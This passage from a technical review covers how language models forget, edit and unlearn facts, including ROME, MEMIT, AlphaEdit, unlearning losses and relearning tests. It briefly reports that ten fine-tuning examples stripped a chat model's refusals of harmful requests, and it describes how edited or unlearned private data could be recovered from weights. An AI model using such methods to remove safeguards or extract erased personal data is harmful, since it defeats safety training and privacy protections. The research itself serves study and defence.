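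In one experiment, a model was trained on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with each batch containing paraphrases of a single fact. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate test of general knowledge, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods. Each method used the optimizer that worked best for it, but sparse memory fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when all three used the same one.

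In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added such memory layers to an existing model with half a billion weights. This model too lost less of its mathematical ability than it did with full fine-tuning, but they didn't compare the method with LoRA.

These results are compatible with the O-LoRA test because two inputs to a memory layer can have no slots in common, while in an ordinary layer nearly every input has some component along nearly every direction. The experiments also measured different kinds of forgetting. Lin and colleagues' 11% is a loss of knowledge from pretraining, which the TF-IDF ranking specifically protects. When they ranked slots against the trivia questions instead of pretraining text, the model forgot more of its general knowledge. The ranking doesn't protect a fact that the model learned fifty batches ago, and with a single score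 for all 1,000 new facts, we can't tell whether the model remembered the early ones less well. The addresses of Ilse Varga and Ilse Vargha could well share slots, and learning one would then disturb the other.

The memory layer makes it unusually clear where an update lands. Lin and colleagues counted the slots shared by a question and all the paraphrases of its fact, and typically found 100 to 500. In three examples they describe in detail, training 25 to 100 slots was enough for the model to answer.

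### Facts that outlast others

A text's content also affects how long a model remembers it. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted absurd paragraphs into the fine-tuning data of Google's PaLM-8B. One stated that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago, riding a space toilet. After training on 200 differently worded versions of the paragraph, the model could still predict many of its key words after 10,000 further training steps without it. Even after only ten presentations, the model could still predict some of the key words.

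The researchers also wrote a mundane paragraph with the same key words as the absurd one, and a jumbled version of the absurd one. The model forgot both much faster than the absurd paragraph. It therefore remembered text best when the text made sense as language but contradicted common knowledge. The experiment used only five absurd paragraphs, so this pattern needs more evidence.

Sun and colleagues relate the finding to research on CLS theory, which holds that material inconsistent with existing knowledge is learned differently from consistent material. The connection is loose, because the theory explains why facts about penguins take longer to learn than facts about trout and do more damage to existing knowledge, but it doesn't obviously predict that the penguin facts will last longer.

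The absurd facts also affected other answers. After learning about the mammals from Uranus, the model also used "79" for how fast mammals run. The researchers call this priming, and it is a closer parallel to McClelland's network, which began to attribute the penguin's abilities to other animals.

They also compared the weight changes from different stages of training. The changes from an absurd paragraph had a cosine similarity of only 0.003 with those from the main fine-tuning task, compared with 0.88 between two blocks of training on the same paragraph. In terms of the interference equation, the main task hardly affected what the paragraph had changed. But the comparison covers only the absurd paragraphs, so it can't explain why the mundane ones faded sooner.

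The memory of an absurd paragraph depended on relatively few weights. Undoing the smallest 90% of the paragraph's weight changes left the memory intact, but undoing the largest 20% erased it. The researchers used this to keep such facts out of a model. Every 500 steps of fine-tuning, they kept only the largest 15% of all accumulated changes and reset the rest. The model still learned its main task, but its accuracy on the absurd paragraph's key words fell to nearly zero, probably because most large changes came from the main task and few of the paragraph's changes were kept. The method has to run while the model is learning the fact, and predicting key words is a weak test of whether the fact is gone.

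In the group's follow-up, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used a much larger set of 1,320 texts and taught each one separately to versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also described polluted water as vermilion. The best predictor of such priming was how low a probability the model assigned to the key word before training. Priming occurred when that probability was below about one in a thousand, with very little above that threshold. Three presentations of a text were enough to show the pattern.

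In PaLM 2, rewriting a text to lead up more gradually to the surprising word reduced priming by a median of 75%. Discarding the largest 8% of weight changes reduced it by a median of 96%, and the model still remembered the text. So the largest changes seem to matter more for spreading a fact into unrelated answers than for remembering it. The researchers don't know why. The result also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that undoing the largest 20% erased the memory, although the models, texts and thresholds were different.

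### Traces of facts that a model can't answer

When Qwen3-4B could no longer answer questions about Zorvathine, the fact might have been gone from its weights, or it might have still been there without the questions retrieving it. O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces of each fact by measuring the log-probability that the model gave to a plain statement of it. They rescaled this measure so that 0 was the original model's value and 1 was the value just after the model had learned the fact.

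In 54 cases with repeated-statement training, the model failed every question about a fact after the twentieth write. A median of 69% of the gain in log-probability remained in these cases, and 68.8% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The newer facts seem to have interfered with the answers more than they erased the older facts.

A higher log-probability is still indirect evidence, because it could partly reflect the model's familiarity with the name "Zorvathine" or with statements of this form. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, controlled for both in an experiment on relearning. The idea goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who showed in 1885 that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Hetherington and Seidenberg used a similar measure on the network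 that learned to add.

Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium" and compared three training histories for each fact. In the first, the model learned the correct fact. In the second, it saw Myrorak and zoridium equally often, but never together. In the third, it learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Every model then trained on the same stream of new facts, without reminders, before learning the correct fact from two statements.

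After 100 steps of the stream, the model relearned facts faster if it had learned them before. Averaged over several points in the first 16 relearning steps, the gain in the log-odds of the right answer was 0.177 nats higher than with the second history. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so a difference of 0.177 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.19.) The advantage appeared in all three training runs. Having learned a wrong element gave no measurable advantage, so practice with questions about Myrorak's element probably doesn't explain the faster relearning.

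To express this in training steps, Zhou also taught the model entirely new facts, which took about four updates to reach a probability of 90%. Earlier learning saved about 0.69 of an update, or 18%. This figure is less certain than the main result because the new facts were a separate set.

The forgetting in this experiment was only partial. When relearning began, the model was still about 0.4 nats ahead on the facts it had once learned. Adjusting for this head start didn't remove the relearning advantage, but such adjustments depend on extrapolation. Zhou could make the model forget more only with training so harsh that it broke the model. The study therefore shows that, in one small model, something specific to a fact can survive partial forgetting and save a modest amount of relearning.

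### Spurious forgetting

A model can also appear to have forgotten thousands of facts at once because it has lost a skill that it needs to answer questions about them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. When they next fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

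To test whether the model still held the original facts, the researchers retrained copies of it on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies taken after the first 150 steps of training on new people, and to 96% in copies taken at the end of that training. The retraining included no facts about the people in the test, so those facts must still have been in the weights. For the same reason, this is much stronger evidence than faster relearning of the same fact.

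Zheng and colleagues say the model had lost "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They found the same effect in safety training. Ten examples that recast Llama-2-7B-Chat as an absolutely obedient agent lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals restored it to about 99%.

Preventing this kind of forgetting was harder than reversing it. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new people, accuracy on the original ones was 11%. It was still only 9.5% to 13% when the weight changes were forced to be orthogonal to the direction that had caused the forgetting, because that direction varied considerably between runs. Freezing the input embeddings and lowest layers raised accuracy to as much as 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old questions worked best by far, raising it to 77%.

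The benefit of freezing the lowest layers seems to conflict with the results of Ramasesh and colleagues, whose image classifiers forgot mainly in the layers near the output. Zheng and colleagues found that changes in the activations began near the bottom and accumulated on the way up, so large changes near the output can start lower down. But that doesn't explain why Ramasesh and colleagues could restore old accuracy by resetting the highest layers. The results may differ because the classifiers had to learn new categories, while the language model had to answer the same kinds of questions about new people.

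### Recovery without reminders

Forgotten material can even come back while a model trains on something else. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten steps on each, and went through the sequence five times. In the second round, the loss on the first article rose as expected until about the sixtieth article, then began to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the model had undone more than half of the forgetting.

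This anticipatory recovery disappeared when the researchers shuffled the articles in each round. The recovery was weak in a model with 160 million weights and stronger in larger ones. Yang and colleagues found that training on one article reduced the loss on the articles before and after it in the sequence. Their explanation is that repeated training in a fixed order makes the network represent neighbouring articles more similarly, so training on the last few articles also helps with the first. The model therefore learned something about the order, but the first article's wording must have stayed in the weights, because the model couldn't have recovered it from the other 99.

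Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, produced a recovery without a repeating sequence and explained how it works. They trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with each group's answers drawn from separate lists. For example, no city was a birthplace in both groups. They then trained it only on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined without recovering again.

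Their explanation starts from the interference term. All questions about birthplaces have similar codes, so every new fact overlaps about equally with every old one. Training on the new facts therefore moves the hidden states for the old questions by about the same amount in the same direction. Since all the new answers come from B's list, that direction favours B's answers over A's. The network then answers questions about A from B's list, although the differences between the hidden states for those questions, which distinguish one person's birthplace from another's, have hardly changed.

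The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales the hidden state to a fixed length in every transformer. Suppose the part of a hidden state that is specific to one person has length 1. If the common shift grows to length 3 at a right angle to it, rescaling the total to length 1 shrinks the specific part to 0.32. At first this helps with the new facts, because their specific parts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, shrinking the specific parts hurts, so training reverses the shift, which also brings back the facts about A. The slow decline comes from smaller changes specific to each fact, which keep accumulating.

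When the researchers subtracted the common part of the change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They then tried the same idea on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, using 422 facts it already knew. Training on invented people with random employers and cities produced the same collapse, recovery and decline. Training on real products and their manufacturers produced a collapse without a recovery. According to Palit and colleagues, there was no recovery because a product indicates what kind of company made it, as a car model indicates a carmaker, so the common shift remains useful.

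In both cases, removing the single direction that accounted for most of the change to each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The main direction of each update, rather than any particular layer, therefore hid the old facts. The result comes from one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways.

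A common shift might also explain the results of O'Neill and colleagues. Training steps on one repeated sentence all push in the same direction, so they would add up to a large shift, while steps on varied examples would partly cancel out. The shift would affect all earlier facts alike, however the model had learned them, and would make later facts turn up in answers about earlier ones. Nobody has tested this by removing the main direction from those updates.

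If later training has shifted the model's answers away from Ilse Varga's address without erasing it, brief training on other people's addresses could bring hers back, as it did for the invented people in Zheng and colleagues' test. Anyone with the model's weights could do this without knowing her address. A later section covers the same attack on models that developers have deliberately made to forget.

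## What happens to the old fact when an editing method writes a new one?

Knowledge editing tries to replace an old fact on purpose, whereas later training can hide one by accident. Suppose Ilse Varga changes her address to one that begins with "kestrel07", and an engineer edits a model to match. If the edit works, the model answers "kestrel07", but that answer alone doesn't show what happened to "heron48".

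### How ROME writes a fact

Meng and colleagues introduced the editing method ROME (rank-one model editing) in the same paper as causal tracing. It changes a single matrix in one middle layer, the W₂ of that layer's MLP, or W for short. At each token, W receives a vector k of neuron activities and returns Wk, which the layer adds to the stream. ROME treats the whole vector k as a key and Wk as its value. An edit takes three steps:

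1. **Find the key.** Run short random texts that end in "Ilse Varga" through the model and average the neuron activities at the last token of the name. The average is k\*.
2. **Find the value.** Use gradient descent to search for a vector v\* that would make the model complete the prompt with "kestrel07" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Ilse Varga is a", so that she remains a person.
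3. **Change the matrix** so that the key produces the value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here Ŵ is the edited matrix, and v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the output the engineer wants and the current output. Λ is this gap, rescaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\*. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys collected from Wikipedia text. C measures how active each neuron is in ordinary text and how strongly neurons are active together.

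The inverse of C limits the damage to other facts. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

This is the same interference term, except that common features count less toward the overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to any personal name and one that responds to "Varga". Let C have diagonal entries of 100 and 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0. Ilse Varga's key is (1, 1) and a stranger's is (1, 0). Using C⁻¹ reduces the stranger's share of the change from half to 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. But it raises the share for a key of (0, 1), which has only the rare feature, from half to about 99%. ROME protects the directions that ordinary text uses most and concentrates the change in those it seldom uses, so Ilse Vargha may get little protection if her name activates the same rare neuron.

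The formula comes from a least-squares problem. If W already fits the old keys and values as well as possible, Ŵ is the matrix that fits them best among all those that map k\* to v\*.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements for a model to adopt. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% with reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. Edits work in only one direction, so the model would need a second edit to answer whose address begins with "kestrel07".

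ROME overwrites the old fact in one narrow sense. The edited layer now returns v\* for Ilse Varga's key, whatever it returned before. But GPT-2 XL has 47 other layers, and ROME doesn't change their weights.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME handles one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It finds the state that the stream should have after layer 8 at the end of each name, then works upwards so that each layer supplies an equal share of the change. Within a layer, it fits all the new keys and values at once. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME applied fact by fact. ROME also reduced GPT-J's accuracy on unrelated facts from 27.0% to 0.9%, while MEMIT left it at 26.6%.

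Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added a stricter form of protection. AlphaEdit takes the keys K₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looks for directions that these keys hardly use. It builds a matrix P that keeps only those directions and replaces the change Δ with ΔP. Since PK₀ is then close to zero,

(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀,

and the layer's output for the sampled facts stays almost the same, however large Δ is. A further term penalizes changes to facts from earlier edits. After 2,000 edits in sequence, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. But its score on similar subjects still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so the protection doesn't extend to everything the model knew. (A later section covers AlphaEdit as an unlearning method.)

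### Edits work where tracing doesn't place the fact

Meng and colleagues had found that tracing and editing both pointed to the middle layers, on average over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked whether the two methods also agree for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly, and located many of them in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then used ROME to edit every fact at nine different layers. On average, the edits achieved 99% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

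Tracing barely predicted which edits would work. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. There is little variation to explain when nearly every edit succeeds, but the result also held when Hase and colleagues measured success on reworded prompts or on similar subjects, and when they edited GPT-2 XL.

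They also tried other kinds of edit, including one that only lowers the probability of the right answer, which is closer to unlearning. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It helped most with an artificial task modeled on tracing, in which the edit had to make the model answer a prompt with a noised name correctly.

There are several ways to read this:

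- *Redundant storage.* Several layers hold the fact, so the one where tracing peaks isn't special. But then an edit to one copy leaves the others pushing towards "heron48", and it can only succeed by outweighing them.
- *Overriding.* The edit outweighs the old answer from a layer that never held it, like the edit to layer 20 in the first section.
- *A different question.* Tracing measures recall, which needn't happen in the layer whose weights store the fact.

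All three could be true at once. The first two imply that the old fact survives the edit, and researchers can test this by trying to bring it back.

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines how a prompt can bring back the old fact after an edit. In one example, a LLaMA3 model was successfully edited to change its answer about who is president of the United States, but it went back to its original answer when the prompt also contained the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" This is weak evidence by itself, since the prompt contains the old answer and the model could have copied it. The paper also traces part of the effect to later attention layers, which bring information about the original fact to the end of the prompt.

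*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works on the weights instead. It needs no training and no information about the edit, and it reversed up to 94% of edits. Someone with only the edited model might therefore recover "heron48" without knowing that anyone had edited Ilse Varga's address.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether edits to different facts all depend on the same weights. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits to CounterFact facts and trained a single mask for all of them. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight in an edited matrix, where a zero removes the weight. Training had three goals: the model should prefer the old answer to the new one, the mask should remove at most about 10% of the weights, and the model's predictions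 should stay close to the original model's. If each edit depended on its own set of weights, a mask trained on some edits shouldn't reverse others.

They then applied the mask to 1,700 ROME edits it hadn't been trained on. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on only the last of the edited layers, and tested it on another 1,000 edits.

| Method | Model | Weights removed from the masked layer | Old answer beats new one | Original top prediction returns |
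|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The ROME mask also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 for ten types of relation absent from its training, so it can't simply have memorized which answers go with which relations.

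Most of the weights it removed were not the ones that ROME had changed most. In GPT-2 XL, the average change to the removed weights was a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. Zeroing the 30% of weights with the largest changes was cruder but reversed more than 90% of edits. That approach requires a copy of the original weights, and anyone who has one can restore them directly.

To see how the edits work, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs raised the score of the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer's contribution to the new answer was 35 times its usual contribution to the old one (4.55 compared with 0.13). Attention in later layers then contributed far more than usual, while the later MLP layers contributed about as much as before. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's output grew less, and attention's contribution jumped in layers 19 to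 21. The mask removed these jumps in both models.

Holmov and colleagues call this overattention. Earlier work, such as *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), treated it as a side effect that spoils a model's other answers when the edited subject appears in the prompt. Holmov and colleagues argue that edits succeed because of it, since the new signal dominates what later attention passes on, and the old fact stays in the weights but no longer reaches the output. They also kept the mask on while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

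### How much the mask proves

The experiment gives good evidence that ROME and MEMIT edits are easy to undo and have something in common. Its implications for the old facts are less clear.

For an edit to count as reversed, the old answer only has to become more probable than the new one. CounterFact deliberately uses new answers that were improbable before the edit, so anything that disables the edit will tend to put the old answer ahead again, even if the model never knew the fact. The models may not have known many of these facts, since the average probability of the original answer before editing was 0.045 in GPT-2 XL and only about 0.00002 in LLaMA-3.2. The return of the original top prediction is a stricter test, but that prediction may also have been a wrong guess. Repeating the experiment on facts that the model demonstrably knew, as Hase and colleagues did in their own experiment,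 would settle whether reversing an edit brings back a known fact.

Even where the model had learned the old fact, we can't tell from the mask where it survived. ROME edits one layer, so whatever the other layers held is still there, and the experiments in an earlier section suggest that memorized text is spread over many layers. The old association may also survive in the edited matrix, because Ŵ is the old W plus a rank-one change. Removing part of that sum could bring the fact back from either source. Holmov and colleagues suggest that this family of methods may be able only to suppress knowledge, but even a single-layer edit that perfectly erased that layer's share of a distributed fact would leave most of the fact in place. A better test would edit every layer that contributes to a fact and then try the mask.

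The evidence about attention also has a milder interpretation. Holmov and colleagues measured what attention added to the answer's score, and this can grow because heads attend more to the name or because the name's state now carries a stronger signal. In Meng and colleagues' original account, MLP layers add a fact to the stream and later attention copies it to the end of the prompt. An edit that used this ordinary route with an unusually strong signal would produce the same jump. ROME chooses v\* to make the new answer as probable as possible, so we should expect a strong signal.

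The drop from 98% to 38% shows that the masked weights matter for editing, but "necessary" is too strong when more than a third of edits still succeed. Holmov and colleagues don't report the same test with a random mask of equal size. ROME's formula also assumes that it can change the whole matrix, so a method that accounted for the blocked weights might do better.

Suppression best explains what these edits do to a fact the model knew well. It fits Hase and colleagues' finding that edits work almost anywhere in the network, and the methods change too few layers to do much else.

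### Facts that should change too

If Ilse Varga's address changes to "kestrel07", the bird in her address changes from a heron to a kestrel. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, and edited models often get them wrong. Holmov and colleagues think this happens because editing suppresses the old fact but leaves it in the network, where other computations can still use it.

The most direct evidence for this comes from edits made by fine-tuning. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) used LoRA to change facts such as a person's citizenship, then asked questions such as who is the head of state of that person's country. Three models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time but answered only about 30% of these questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for questions about their original facts.

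Shi then examined the stream in Qwen2.5-7B at the words that stand for the country, and compared it with the stream when the model reads each country's name in a neutral sentence. At layer 24 of 28, the stream was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after it. The model could name the new country when asked, but for most of the two-step questions the stream was still closer to the old one. Replacing it with the stream for the new country raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%.

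Training can make the same correction. Shi added a loss term that pulls the state after a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [name]" towards the state for the new country, and accuracy rose to 62% to 71%. The alignment loss that Dai and colleagues used against the Knowing–Using Gap pulls a name's middle-layer state towards its later one. It reached 11% to 25% here, which was worse than plain fine-tuning. So moving a state from a later layer to the middle layers isn't enough if that state is the wrong one.

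Methods that edit MLP layers directly have the same difficulty to varying degrees. *SUIT* (2025) gives results for 100 single edits on RippleEdits, a benchmark of implied facts:

| Question type | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically from the edit | 19% | 21% |
| Two-step questions that start from the edited fact | 26% | 48% |
| Two-step questions that lead to the edited fact through another subject | 0% | 0% |

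The zeros make sense because the methods attach the new value to a key computed at the end of the subject's name, and a question that only describes the subject doesn't contain the name. AlphaEdit's 48% is harder to reconcile with the idea that such edits never reach the knowledge other computations use. Shi also found that AlphaEdit, unlike plain fine-tuning, moves the intermediate state towards the new entity, and attributes this to AlphaEdit writing the fact where the model stores its own facts.

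Writing the same fact into several layers also helps. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) attributes some of ROME's failures to the first step finishing too late for the second. Its multi-layer method raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that different steps of a question use different layers.

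Suppression can't be the whole explanation, though. In the experiments on the Knowing–Using Gap, models failed at two-step questions about newly learned facts, which had no old answer to suppress. Pretraining also stores many implied facts separately. A model may have learned from a different page that Ilse Varga's address contains a heron, and editing the address wouldn't necessarily change that.

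### Thousands of edits

A model's general abilities also decline after many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tracked GPT-J through a long series of single edits with ROME and MEMIT. At first, each edit slightly damaged other facts. Then the model abruptly collapsed, just as the weights in the edited layers shifted sharply from their original values.

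AlphaEdit delays the decline. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its results for 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. They measured how often the new answer was more probable than the old, so a model guessing at random would score about 50%:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
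| LLaMA3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether GPT-J's rebound was real or an artefact of the evaluation. LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Edited models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, though a fault in the published code may partly explain this. AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 even at 2,000 edits. Gemma-2 rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may invalidate AlphaEdit's calculation of what to write.

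A model can take many more edits when a method computes them all together rather than one after another. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model, earlier than in the reproduction study. When all the edits were computed together, editing still worked at 10,000. Liu and colleagues also proved upper limits on how large the weights can grow. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, and logarithmically if each edit takes the earlier keys into account, as in AlphaEdit. It doesn't rise with the number of edits if the weights always equal those of a single joint edit, and the paper derives a way to maintain this as new facts arrive one by one. These are worst-case limits, but they match the order in which the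 methods failed.

The direction of the changes also matters. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) linked a model's general abilities to the dominant singular directions of its weight matrices, the directions in which a matrix has its strongest effects. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions, and protecting them preserved much of the models' ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

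Suppression might contribute to the collapse, because outweighing the old answer requires a large change to the weights. In Holmov and colleagues' experiments, a single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL raised its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text) from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and one edit raised it to more than 21 million. But 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits raised it only to 17.9, and the mask reversed most of those edits too. A model can therefore hold many suppressed facts without losing its general abilities, and the way the changes accumulate seems to matter more.

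Edits may also fade when someone fine-tunes the model on other material. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts were less durable than facts from pretraining, and more likely to survive if fine-tuning did not change the edited layer. It suggests that an edited fact is stored mostly in one layer, while pretraining spreads a fact over many. If so, "kestrel07" would be easier to lose than the original "heron48", and ordinary fine-tuning could bring back Ilse Varga's old address.

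## Do unlearning methods erase knowledge or hide it?

If Ilse Varga wants her address removed altogether, the engineer has no replacement answer and can only train the model away from "heron48". Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model with the two-loss recipe from the first section and differ mainly in the loss they use for the forget set.

### Five common methods

Let p be the model's current probability for a forget-set answer of n tokens, and p₀ its probability before unlearning. β and λ are hyperparameters.

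| Method | What training minimizes | When the push fades |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p | Never |
| Gradient difference | log p + λ × retain loss | When the retain loss pushes back equally hard |
| NPO | (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) | When p is far below p₀ |
| SimNPO | (2/β) log(1 + p^(β/n)) | When the probability per token is low |
| RMU | Distance of activations from a random target | When the activations reach the target |

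Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then must forget some of them. The model's general ability soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. This happens because gradient ascent lowers log p, where p is the probability the model gives the answer, and log p has no lower limit. Its gradient with respect to the answer token's score is 1 − p, which is 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the answer and 0.999 when the probability is down to 0.1%. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest after the model has stopped giving the answer. Gradient difference adds a retain loss to offset some of the damage.

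Negative preference optimization (NPO), which the same paper introduced, multiplies the gradient by 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β). This factor starts at 1 and, with β = 1, falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before. NPO was the first method to get reasonable results when forgetting half of the TOFU authors, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *Simplicity Prevails* that NPO can waste effort on answers the model barely knew, because it compares each answer's probability with its starting value, p₀. Their variant, SimNPO, leaves out p₀ and uses the average probability per token, so that a long answer doesn't count as forgotten merely because it is long. Without p₀, however, nothing in the forget loss keeps the model near its original state. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO models often drift from that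 state and lose general ability, even with a retain loss.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations of chosen layers in a random direction on forget-set text and keeps them close to their original values on other text.

### Many weight changes satisfy the same loss

None of these losses determines which weights should change. RMU comes closest, but a layer's activations depend on the weights of every layer below it. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, add that losses based on probability don't specify what the model should output instead. The lost probability can go to a few other answers or spread over many, or the drop can come from general damage to the model's predictions. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, found that in small image classifiers, methods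 with the same forget loss could behave very differently from one another and from a retrained model.

Suppose a neuron responds to "Ilse Varga" with strength k = 2, and its value raises the score of "heron48" by v = 3 per unit, so it adds kv = 6 to the score. An unlearning method could cancel this increase by changing different weights. It could set k to 0, set v to 0, or make another neuron subtract 6.

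Small gradient steps change k in proportion to v, and v in proportion to k, which keeps v² − k² constant at 5. By the time the push reaches 0, k is 0 and v is √5, or about 2.24. The neuron no longer responds to the name, but it has kept three-quarters of its value. (If k had started out larger than v, the value would have gone to zero and the response would have survived.)

The surviving part also speeds up relearning. For a given error, a small training step raises the score in proportion to k² + v². That sum is 5 here and 0.02 for a fresh neuron with k and v both at 0.1, so the score initially rises 250 times as fast. A real network has many other neurons that can learn the answer, so the advantage should be much smaller.

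### Retraining on some facts, testing on others

The simplest relearning test is to fine-tune an unlearned model on its forget set and measure how quickly it recovers the answers. But any model can learn facts from text that contains them, so fast recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge was only hidden unless the model is compared with one that never learned those facts.

One solution is to give the same training to a model that never saw the forget set, much as Zhou used control histories to measure relearning after ordinary forgetting. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) does this for image classifiers and counts only recovery beyond that model's as evidence that something specific survived. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), classifiers unlearned with two methods had passed tests of their outputs, but after retraining on five images they regained 90% accuracy on the forgotten class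 sooner than the comparison models. Classifiers unlearned with another method didn't recover in the time allowed.

A second solution is to keep the tested answers out of the retraining. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) splits the forgotten facts into two groups, T and V, retrains the unlearned model on T, and tests it on V. The facts must be independent, so that knowing T doesn't help the model guess V. For example, T could contain the addresses of Ilse Varga's neighbours, and V could contain hers. As in Zheng and colleagues' test of accidental forgetting, if the model recovers answers it wasn't retrained on, they must have survived in the weights.

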